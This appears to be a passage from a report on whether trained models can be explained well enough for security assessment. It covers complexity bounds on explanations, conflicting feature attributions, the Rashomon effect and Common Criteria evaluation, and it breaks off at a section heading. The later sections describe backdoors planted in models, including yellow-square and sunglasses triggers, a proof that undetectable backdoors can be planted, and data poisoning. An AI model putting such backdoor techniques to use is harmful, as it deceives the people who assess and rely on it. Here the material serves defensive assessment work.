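Another count shows that the exponential growth is real for the hardest functions. A grid with ten divisions along each of ten inputs has ten billion cells. Each cell can hold either a small bump or a small dip, with a height or depth of 0.05, that returns to zero at the cell's edges. This gives 2^(10 billion) functions, all Lipschitz continuous with L = 1. Any two of them differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cell, so an explanation whose error is always below 0.05 can fit only one of them. Some of these functions must therefore need explanations of at least ten billion bits. The count does not show whether trained networks resemble these functions, but a network with fewer than ten billion bits of weights cannot be one that needs an explanation that long.

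Explanations that cover only a small neighbourhood can be much shorter. If the input moves by no more than δ / L, the output moves by no more than δ, so a single number is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood. Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only slowly even for larger neighbourhoods. The proof divides the neighbourhood into smaller parts and assumes that a short program can supply the right value for each part without storing the values. That assumption fails for functions such as the bumps and dips, whose values follow no pattern. This leaves only the single-number explanation, which holds within a distance of δ / L. For the ten-fold tent map, where L is 1,024, an explanation with an error of at most 0.1 reaches only about 0.0001 in each direction.

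Real data can also make explanations shorter. Photographs of faces, for instance, fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Rao shows that if a model's inputs all lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, the length of the grid explanation depends on the surface's number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. This is encouraging for someone who wants to know how a model treats ordinary inputs, but it is less useful to an assessor, because the result concerns the average error on ordinary data and an attacker can choose inputs off the surface.

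### Performance, complexity and complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang start from the task that the model has to perform. In May 2026 they published a proof that four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The environment is complex, meaning that the correct outputs are hard to compute from the inputs.
- The model performs well.
- People can understand the explanation of the model.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

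They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed mechanical procedure can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision. They measure performance by perplexity, a standard measure for language models, which they define as one divided by the probability that the model gives to the correct output, so lower is better.

Suzuki and Wang don't need to define understandability, because whatever else people require of an explanation, it has to be short enough for them to read and remember. If no complete explanation is short, then none is understandable. They argue that proving no short explanation exists also rules out long texts that are easy to understand because they are repetitive, since such a text always has a short equivalent. For example, a one-line program can print the digits 01 a million times.

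Their main result is an inequality:

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to output y for input x, so the first term is the logarithm of the perplexity. ℓ is the length in bits of a complete explanation of the model's behaviour on x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The inequality also holds on average over many inputs.

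The proof turns the explanation into a program for the output. Someone with a complete explanation can calculate the probability of every output and assign short codes to the likely ones and longer codes to the rest. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a code of about ten bits. The explanation, the code for y and a fixed decoding program are together enough to reproduce y, so their combined length cannot be less than the length of the shortest program that produces y. The remaining logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

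Suppose a model works like a telephone directory, taking one of 10,000 names and returning a seven-digit number, and the numbers follow no pattern. Each number carries about 23 bits, so for a single name the inequality only requires an explanation about as long as the number itself. The inequality has this weakness for any model, because a program can always produce an output by quoting it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the output. For a model that answers yes or no, applying the inequality to one input sets no useful minimum length for the explanation.

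It becomes more informative if one treats all the names as a single input and all the numbers as a single output. The shortest program for the whole output is then about 230,000 bits long. A model that gives every correct number a probability close to 1 has a log-perplexity close to zero, so its complete explanation must contain the directory and be about 230,000 bits long. If the model knows only half of the numbers and guesses the others blindly, its log-perplexity is about 115,000 bits and the explanation can be half as long. This is the trade-off Suzuki and Wang have in mind, in which a shorter complete explanation means worse performance.

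Complexity that comes from chance does not force an explanation to be long. Usually, no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can output the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. But the best possible model gives heads and tails each a probability of one half, so its log-perplexity is also 1,000 bits, and one sentence explains the model completely. Complexity in fine details need not make an explanation long either. Suzuki and Wang construct an environment whose exact probabilities can be arbitrarily complex, but in which a simple model performs almost perfectly. Their theorem is informative only when the outputs are complex and the model still predicts them well.

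Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment, so it is hard to measure how far this applies to language. They suggest that this complexity must be large, because text generation was poor until very large models arrived. This history shows that short programs for producing good text are hard to find, which is some evidence that none exist. A general chatbot can also recall many names, dates and quotations that follow no pattern, like the numbers in the directory, so a complete explanation of it plausibly has to be long. This is much less clear for a network that detects faults in a power grid from a few measurements.

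### What people can follow

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished two such limits in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. For trained models, the two limits are nearly the same. The weights always provide an accurate explanation, so a decision can be unexplainable only if people cannot understand the accurate explanations. The distinction still helps in deciding whether to look for a better explanation or find ways to help the reader.

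Both of Yampolskiy's terms depend on what people can understand, and Kolmogorov complexity is an imperfect substitute for that, partly because no program can calculate it for every text. Suppose that one could. A second program could then use it to go through all possible texts in order and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This second program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the text it prints would have a complexity below a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same applies to functions. An assessor who has failed to find a short explanation of a model usually cannot prove that there is none, so these theorems will rarely show that a specific model is inexplicable.

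A short program can also be hard to analyse. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 turn any input into a string of apparently random bits, and the complete instructions take only a few pages. Suppose a program opens a door if the SHA-256 hash of the password matches a stored value. An engineer can read every line and see exactly how the program works, but cannot tell which password will open the door. The code is a short, complete and faithful explanation, but it leaves an important security question unanswered. The engineer does learn from it that a secret password exists, which testing with random passwords would almost certainly miss.

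For this reason, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort it demands from its users. It adds that formulas for this effort usually measure some form of size. Effort also depends on what the reader already knows. "It plays chess by looking three moves ahead" is a short explanation for someone who knows the rules. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, this kind of background knowledge is absorbed into a fixed constant, which limits how much the length of a description can change from one programming language to another. The constant is negligible for a description of a billion bits, but it can exceed the length of an explanation that fits on a page.

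Some long explanations are manageable, too. The numbers in the telephone directory come to 70,000 digits, as many as the record for reciting pi, and follow no pattern, so by Suzuki and Wang's standard no understandable explanation of the whole directory exists. Yet anybody can use it, because the names are in alphabetical order, each entry makes sense on its own, and a computer can quickly find every number with a given prefix. One person can hold a complete explanation in mind only if it is short, but people often manage by consulting one part at a time.

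Teams can handle even longer explanations. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, 1,000 people who each read for eight hours a day could get through the 28 billion bits of a small language model in about eight days. But unlike the entries in the directory, a network's weights can't be understood separately, because the effect of each one depends on many others. If each person read a thousandth of the weights, they would have little useful information to share with one another. Tools and teams therefore help with a long explanation if it divides into parts that people can understand and check separately, and finding such parts is most of the work of explaining a trained network.

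### Faithful answers to narrow questions

The theorems apply to explanations that determine the model's output for every input in question. Many useful statements about a model don't do this. "Raising an applicant's income never turns an approval into a refusal" is true of the bank's decision tree and could also be true of a network with a billion weights, though it leaves most of either model's behaviour unspecified. Neither the complexity gap theorem nor the inequality prevents a short statement like this from being exactly true of a very complex model.

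Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, instead of aiming for complete faithfulness. They have not yet worked out the limits of partly faithful explanations. Rao proposes that anyone requiring an explanation specify its purpose, the inputs it must cover, the largest acceptable error, and the form it may take. Only something as complex as the model can meet a demand for full explainability with no permitted error. By that standard, BSI's objective for secure use, "fully understanding the decision-making process of a system", is out of reach for a large language model, at least for a single person.

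The purpose of an explanation also determines which errors matter. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant, who needs a short list of changes that would really get the loan approved, with a scientist looking for new protein interactions. The scientist can spend longer on the explanation and rule out false leads, but does not want it to miss anything. A security assessor is in a similar position. The assessor loses some time if an explanation lists a few harmless inputs as important, but could approve a model with a backdoor if it omits the yellow square.

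An assessor therefore needs more than an average error over ordinary inputs. Suppose a short set of rules agrees with an access-control model on 99.99 per cent of a million recorded requests. The rules are wrong for the other 100, which may be harmless or may include one that lets an attacker in. The figure also doesn't cover unrecorded requests. To rely on the rules, the assessor needs a limit on their error for every request the attacker in the threat model could send, or a separate check of the model where there is no such limit.

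Some narrow questions have long answers. A full answer to "Which requests does the model wrongly accept?" is a list or a rule that may be as complicated as the model itself, but "Can any request without a valid key open the door?" has a yes-or-no answer, however large the model is. Finding that answer may take an enormous amount of computation, and a proof of it may be too long for anyone to read, but software can check the proof. An assessor can therefore make progress on a model that is too long to follow by choosing questions with short answers, provided there is some way to establish those answers.

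## Outputs with several conflicting explanations

An output is not uniquely explainable if several conflicting explanations fit it equally well and nothing in the model gives a reason to prefer one. This can happen even when each explanation is short and accurate, and in a function as small as a single multiplication, so it is a different problem from explanations that are too long to follow.

### Dividing a joint effect

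The function f = a × b outputs 6 when a = 3 and b = 2, and 1 at a reference point where both inputs are 1. An attribution has to divide this difference of 5 between a and b. An obvious method is to change one input at a time and credit each input with the resulting change in the output.

| Order of changes | Output at each step | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1, 3, 6 | 2 | 3 |
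| b, then a | 1, 2, 6 | 4 | 1 |

Both attributions add up to 5, but b matters more in the first and a in the second. The function gives no reason to prefer either order.

The explanations conflict because the inputs interact. Changing a alone adds 2 and changing b alone adds 1, but changing both adds 5, so the remaining 2 comes only from changing them together. An attribution scores each input separately, so it must assign this 2 to one input or split it between them. Here, the input changed second receives all of it.

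An assessor can avoid the choice by reporting the joint effect separately, as 2 for a, 1 for b and 2 for the pair. There is only one such breakdown for a given reference point. However, the number of possible joint effects grows quickly with the number of inputs, so the explanation may become too long to follow.

In a linear function, each input's contribution to a change in the output is the same whichever input changes first. With f = 3a + 2b, moving (a, b) from (1, 1) to (3, 2) raises the output from 5 to 13. In either order, a contributes 6 and b contributes 2, because the effect of changing one does not depend on the value of the other.

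Attributions in a linear function still depend on the reference point. Measured from (0, 0), a contributes 9 and b contributes 4. Measured from (3, 0), a contributes nothing, because it has not changed, and b again contributes 4. Which reference point to use depends on the question, such as why an applicant scored higher than the average applicant, or higher than last year. Knowing the question can settle the reference point, but it usually doesn't settle the order in which to change the product's inputs.

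The distance network's output at a = 5 and b = 2 can be explained by a being three too high or by b being three too low. These two explanations also use different reference points. The first compares (5, 2) with (2, 2), where only a differs, and the second compares it with (5, 5), where only b differs. The network outputs 0 at both reference points.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing the gains of a group among its members. In the product example, a gets (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 and b gets (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. In general, for input j:

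φⱼ = the average, over all orders, of v(S with j added) − v(S)

S is the set of inputs that come before j in the order, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their reference values. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution tools, applies this rule to trained models, usually with a sample of the training data in place of a single reference point.

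Shapley proved that, once v is fixed, this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total change, inputs with identical effects get identical credit, an input that never affects the output gets none, and the credits for a sum of two functions are the sums of the credits for each. The rule treats every order as equally relevant. It also relies on outputs for mixtures of the actual input and the reference, and these mixtures may be unrealistic. In a loan application, a mixture might combine an age of 19 with 30 years of employment.

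Integrated gradients change all the inputs together, in a straight line from the reference point to the actual input. At each point on the line, the gradient measures how fast the output responds to each input, and the method adds up these responses:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + t(x − r)) dt

Here x is the actual input and r is the reference point. The product changes at a rate of b as a changes, and b averages 1.5 on the way from 1 to 2. The credit for a is therefore its change (2) times 1.5, or 3. The credit for b is its change (1) times the average of a (2), or 2. This convention assumes that the straight line is the right path and that the model has gradients along it, which rules out decision trees.

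The two conventions agree on the product but not in general. For the distance network, the output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 3 at the input (5, 2). The Shapley values are 3 for a and 0 for b, because b adds 2 if it changes first and subtracts 2 if it changes second, which averages to 0. Integrated gradients give 5 to a and −2 to b, because a is larger than b all along the straight line from the reference to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions another such example by Sundararajan and Najmi, who found it unclear which method was correct.

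An assessor could easily misread the Shapley value of 0 for b as meaning that b has no effect on the output. The value is a correct average, but an attacker who raises b from 2 to 3 lowers the output from 3 to 2.

### What an attribution reveals about the model

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such misreadings are hard to rule out. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and wants to know how the model responds to a small change in one feature, for instance whether the output rises or falls.

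Two models with a single input show the difficulty. Let the reference point be x = 0 and the actual input x = 1:

- Model A outputs x.
- Model B outputs 1.5x up to x = 0.8, and 2 − x beyond that.

Both models output 0 at the reference point and 1 at the actual input, so any attribution that accounts for the whole change must be 1 for both. But a small increase in x raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and the user cannot tell from the attribution which model it describes.

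The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. "Linear" describes the method, not the model. If a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

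Two further conditions apply. The reference data must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. Linear models are not rich enough, and these methods recover their behaviour exactly, so non-linearity does make explanations less informative in this respect.

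Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rising", for the rising model on which it does worst. Sensitivity is the same for "falling". The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Bilodeau and colleagues are referring to this inequality when they say that a method does no better than random guessing. A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. A user who always answers "rising" has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better combination than these.

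The theorem means that users need some further knowledge about a model before they can rely on its attributions. It does not mean that attributions are random or mislead users half of the time, because its guarantee covers the worst model in the class. Knowledge of the model matters more in security than elsewhere, because an attacker who can tamper with the model can deliberately make its attributions unreliable.

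To test ordinary models, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some tabular data. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, so they are weaker evidence against heat maps used to identify whole regions.

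Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly by changing the features and recording the outputs. For example, an assessor might ask whether changing ten features, such as the pixels under a watermark, by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect such an effect with a probability of over 90 per cent and no false alarms, assuming that the output never changes faster than the input. A function as steep as the ten-fold tent map would need far more evaluations, and the number also grows exponentially with the number of features. The method is therefore practical for testing a few inputs that an attacker controls, but not for testing every pixel of a photograph.

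### Disagreement between methods in practice

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, February 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered two methods to disagree if they differed in the most important features, the order of those features, or the direction of their effects. Nearly all thought that raw attribution scores could not be compared between methods.

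The team then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of the models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for criminal defendants, would rate someone as high-risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that one method tended to reverse the other's order of importance. On a model that sorts news texts by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, a method for approximating Shapley values, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions of an image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

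Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a feature, while gradients multiplied by the input measure how much the feature contributes compared with a value of zero. For the linear function 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 4, the gradients are 3 and 2, but the contributions are 3 and 8. Both methods are right, even though the first ranks a higher and the second ranks b higher.

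This probably explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, which applies a simple curve to a linear function, so non-linearity may well add to the problem.

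In an online study, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. The team also asked how participants resolved conflicts between explanations at work, and reported that 12 of the 14 who had met the problem (86 per cent) used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do.

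Choosing the more intuitive explanation is risky in a security assessment. A yellow square has no obvious connection with speed limits, so someone who did not suspect a backdoor might reject the one explanation that pointed to it.

A follow-up, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes making agreement between explanation methods a training goal, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could help people who are still building a model, but it does not resolve a disagreement about a model already in use. Methods that agree can also all be wrong.

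### Several accounts of one network

Accounts of what happens inside a network can also conflict. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network carries out and where each step takes place. A circuit is a part of the network that they propose as the source of a particular behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single account. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate.

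One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or, which works like a staircase light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. A network could compute this function from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up. Alternatively, it could check whether only the first switch is up or only the second one is.

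The researchers first found 85 circuits that gave exactly the same answers as the whole network when everything else was removed. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for them in the network. To test a match, they replaced a value inside the network with the value it would have for a different input, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to parts of the network.

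As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and none of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

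These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ in ways that matter to an assessor. Méloux and colleagues count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection, and they treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network with spare capacity may also contain several mechanisms that do the same job, so more than one circuit could be right. The researchers acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

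In one set of experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. One suggestion is to use stricter criteria that also account for the parts of the network left out of a circuit. Another is to accept several explanations, as long as each helps people predict or control the model.

The second option is enough for some security purposes but not for others. Two circuits that agree on all the test inputs may differ on an input an attacker chooses. Someone who disables one circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour may leave another that can still produce it.

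### Several models with equal performance

Developers can often train many models that perform equally well but work differently. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

Suppose a bank has two figures for each applicant's income, a from payslips and b from tax returns, and the two are always equal in the training data. The models 2a, 2b and a + b give the same score to every applicant in that data. Each has a clear but different explanation, since the first uses only payslips, the second only tax returns, and the third both. The difference matters for security because someone who can forge payslips but not tax returns can manipulate the first and third models but not the second.

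Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this means for rankings of features by importance. Their paper is a preprint from May 2026, and all three are independent researchers. They prove that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all of the following properties:

- It is faithful, so it matches the attributions of each model.
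- It is stable, so it is the same for all the models.
- It is complete, so it decides which of any two features is more important.

The proof is short. A stable and complete ranking has to put either payslips or tax returns first for every model. If it puts payslips first, it is unfaithful to any model that relies more on tax returns. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it doesn't show how often real models satisfy that assumption.

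"Complete" has a different meaning here than in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. Caraker and colleagues misdescribe that theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

Researchers surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable feature rankings are. For each dataset, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a popular tool for building models from many decision trees, and changed only the random seed. They then used SHAP to rank the features. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 per cent of its models, meaning at least three of the 20, had at least one pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for those with 20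 or more.

The survey counts a dataset as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, so it does not show that 68 per cent of rankings are unreliable. It also covers only tree-based models and benchmark datasets. When the researchers tried other training settings on eight of the datasets, between 50 and 75 per cent of the eight were unstable.

Caraker and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models may be too few to reveal a pair whose order changes in 10 per cent of cases. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at about 60 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another. The binomial distribution gives a 61 per cent chance of at least two models with the less common order and a 32 per cent chance of at least three, so they probably interpreted the threshold in two different ways.

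Chance can also make a dataset look unstable. A pair whose order changes in only 5 per cent of cases has a probability of about 7.5 per cent of producing three dissenters, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily cross the threshold. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be higher or lower than 68 per cent.

Their more detailed experiments suggest that a ranking is most likely to change when two features are both strongly correlated and similarly important. In a breast cancer dataset, two closely related measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48 per cent of comparisons between models. In data from Lending Club, an American lender, three pairs of features were correlated, but all three kept a stable order because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

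The effect also occurs in neural networks. On the breast cancer data, 87 per cent of all feature pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks, compared with 37 per cent for XGBoost. Some of this instability could have come from KernelSHAP, which uses random samples. To check, the researchers ran it 20 times on one network with different samples. Only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

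Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of about 25 models to obtain a stable ranking of features, and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. The average describes what the models have in common, which is useful for learning about the data but can be misleading about the one model that an organisation uses. For example, if an attacker planted a backdoor directly in that model's weights, the other models would not contain it, and the average would largely hide its effect.

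### Fixed and retrained models

For an assessor who examines one fixed model, the relevant conflicts are between attribution methods and between accounts of the model's internal workings. The existence of other, equally good models doesn't make the explanation of this one ambiguous. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed training procedure with a fixed seed produces a reproducible ranking. If an exact method, such as integrated gradients with a set reference point, gives different results when repeated on the same model and input, something is wrong with the calculation. Sampling methods such as KernelSHAP can vary a little between runs, and larger samples reduce the variation.

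The Rashomon effect matters when the developer retrains the model or the assessor examines a separately trained copy. An explanation of one model may not apply to the other, even if both are equally accurate. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 models and 10,000 loan applications, 43 per cent of the refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on the model. After such a change, an attacker could succeed by forging a different document. Explanation methods can also conflict with each other when applied to the new model, as can accounts of its internal workings, because this can happen with any non-linear model.

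Some facts are not in dispute in any of these situations. Both attributions of the product are compatible with outputs of 1, 3, 2 and 6 for the four combinations of old and new values. An assessor can work out whether an attacker who controls only a can push the output above 5 without choosing between them. With b = 2, the attacker needs to raise a above 2.5. Such questions have a single answer, unlike "How important is a?" Keeping to them also gives an interested party less opportunity to pick whichever explanation looks most favourable.

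### Telling the cases apart

An assessor who lacks a single clear explanation can use the following procedure to find out why:

1. Fix the version of the model, the inputs to cover, the reference point, the question and the largest acceptable error. Explanations that answer different questions do not conflict.
2. Compare each explanation with the model's actual behaviour on those inputs, and discard any that is wrong by more than the acceptable error.
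3. If several short explanations remain and conflict, look for a test on which they make different predictions, and carry it out. If no possible test can separate them, the output is not uniquely explainable in the chosen form.
4. If no short explanation remains, treat the output as hard to understand, because the search may have missed one.
5. Conclude that no explanation is both short and faithful only if there is an argument that covers every possible short explanation.

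The third step separates real ambiguity from ordinary uncertainty. If one explanation implies that a classifier ignores yellow squares and another implies that it responds to them, testing it on a photograph with a yellow square can show which is right. No such test exists for the two attributions of the product, because they differ only in how they assign the joint effect. The assessor can still report that both inputs raise the output, since a receives between 2 and 4 and b between 1 and 3, depending on the order. Which input ranks higher depends on the convention.

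A model can fall under more than one heading. For example, its full computation may be too long to follow, and short attributions for one of its outputs may conflict with each other. The assessor should therefore go through the procedure separately for each question.

| Case | What the assessor has | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to understand | A faithful explanation that is too long or intricate, and no short one so far | The 60,000 weights of the digit-reading network LeNet-5 | Look for a shorter explanation or ask a narrower question |
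| Not uniquely explainable | Several short explanations that no test of the model can separate | The attributions (2, 3) and (4, 1) for a × b | Report what they have in common, or state the joint effect separately |
| No explanation both short and faithful | An argument that rules out every short explanation | A complete account of a directory of 10,000 telephone numbers without a pattern | Accept a stated error or ask a narrower question |

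## What a security assessment needs to know about a model

The last step of the claim is that if people cannot explain a model's outputs, nobody can reliably assess the system's security. This holds only if an assessor needs such explanations. Evaluators have judged the security of conventional software for decades, and their methods show what knowledge an assessment relies on and how much of it is missing for a trained model.

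### From requirement to source code

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. An independent laboratory evaluates the product, and a national authority (BSI in Germany) certifies the result. Persson's *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers* (2024) explains that the standard provides a common set of requirements so that the results of independent evaluations are comparable. A successful evaluation establishes a level of confidence that the product meets its requirements, but it does not prove that nobody can break the product.

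The developer starts with a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it faces, the assumptions about its surroundings and the functions that protect it. Suppose the product is a door controller that reads cards and must open the door only for cards on a list. The evaluator follows this requirement through increasingly detailed descriptions of the product and checks that each agrees with the one before. The table compares this controller with one that recognises faces.

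| Description | Card reader | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The door opens only for listed cards | The door opens only for enrolled people |
| Functional specification | Card in, "open" or "stay shut" out | Camera image in, "open" or "stay shut" out |
| Design | One part reads the card, one searches the list, one drives the lock | One part finds the face, a network turns it into 128 numbers, one compares these with stored numbers, one drives the lock |
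| Implementation | Source code for every part | Source code for most parts, several million weights for the network |

This tracing is part of the class that Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Common Criteria Quick Reference Card* lists as ADV (development). Other classes cover testing and vulnerability assessment, in which the evaluator tries to break the product. The classes support each other, because an evaluator who has traced a requirement down to the code has a better idea of where to attack.

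The standard has seven assurance levels. From the fourth level upwards, the evaluator compares at least a sample of the source code with the design. In the card reader's code, the evaluator might find 40 lines that search the list and one that also accepts card number 0000. Tests with ordinary cards would almost certainly miss that line, but a person reading the code would notice it.

### Where learned weights break the chain

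For the face-recognition door, the evaluator can still read the code that compares the 128 numbers and operates the lock. But the requirement also depends on the network giving clearly different numbers for different people, and the evaluator can't identify which weights ensure this. The design states the purpose of the network as a whole, but the weights came from training, and nobody gave them individual purposes.

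The implementation representation, a term that Common Criteria (2025) covers in its corrections to the standard, is the least abstract description of a product's security functions, which the developer can build from it without further design decisions. It is usually source code, but a file of weights arguably fits the definition too. An evaluator given the weights could therefore have the complete implementation and still be unable to show that it corresponds to the design. The three lowest assurance levels do not require the evaluator to compare the implementation with the design, so a product containing a neural network could in principle be certified at one of them, though with less assurance.

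Evaluators seldom need to read a program's machine code because a compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning of the source code. Training gives no similar assurance, so evaluators can't skip a network's weights on the grounds that the training data and training program are the real source, as a developer might argue. A set of labelled faces does not determine what the network will do with a new face, and two training runs on the same data can produce networks that treat it differently.

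In their 2020 paper on the vulnerabilities of neural networks, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel call this lack of readability "very dangerous from the perspective of IT security" because people can essentially detect attacks only when the model behaves incorrectly, not by inspecting it. Incorrect behaviour can also be hard to notice. Ordinary tests will show if an attacker has tampered with the training data to make a model less accurate overall, but the effect is harder to see if the tampering only makes the model worse at recognising stop signs, because stop signs make up a small part of the test data.

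A backdoor can escape both inspection and testing, like the one triggered by the yellow square on the stop sign. In an example by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, a face-recognition system identifies anyone who wears a special pair of sunglasses as one particular person. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under a basic assumption of cryptography, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect. The assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

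This theorem shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but not how often it happens. It also gives assessors a reason to examine more than the finished model. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel recommend that developers document the whole process, from the data to the finished weights, and digitally sign the records. If the original source of the data is trustworthy, an assessor with access to a sample of the data can then show with high probability that nobody poisoned it along the way. Such records can rule out an attack that inspecting the model might miss, though they do not explain the model.

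### From the average case to the worst case

Suppose an assessor shows a face-recognition door a million photographs of strangers and it never opens. If these are a random sample of the strangers who will approach the door, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about three in a million. At three in a million, the chance of a million correct results in a row would be only 0.999997^1,000,000, or about 5 per cent. With 1,000 strangers a day, an error rate below that limit means the door would open wrongly about once a year at most.

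Suppose the network has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one photograph in a billion. A million random photographs have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including the trigger. The assessor's estimate is still correct for ordinary visitors, but an attacker who knows the trigger can open the door every time.

An assessor can estimate how well a model performs on average by testing a random sample of inputs, without any explanation of the model. The worst case depends less on how rare harmful inputs are than on whether an attacker can find one. Even the digit reader LeNet-5 has 2^6272 possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. Attackers do not need to, because they can search efficiently for adversarial examples that would rarely occur by chance, as Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel point out.

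The assessor therefore has to search as an attacker would, or find an argument that covers every input the attacker could use. A failed search is weak evidence of security if the assessor carried out the attacks badly. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel say that researchers have often made such mistakes, and recommend extra tests to check that the attacks worked properly. They also recommend assuming that the attacker knows which defences the system uses. Assuming that the attacker also has full knowledge of the model gives a worst-case estimate.

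The worst case still depends on the threat model. If forcing a window is easier than fooling the camera, a reasonable attacker will force the window. Once the owner has fitted bars, the same attacker may try to fool the camera, so assessors who dismissed attacks on the camera's model as too difficult need to update their assessment.

Explanations could help with the search. If an explanation of the network mentioned sunglasses, the assessor would know to try them next. Whether the assessor can rely on the explanation depends partly on who produced it.

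### Explanations from an interested party

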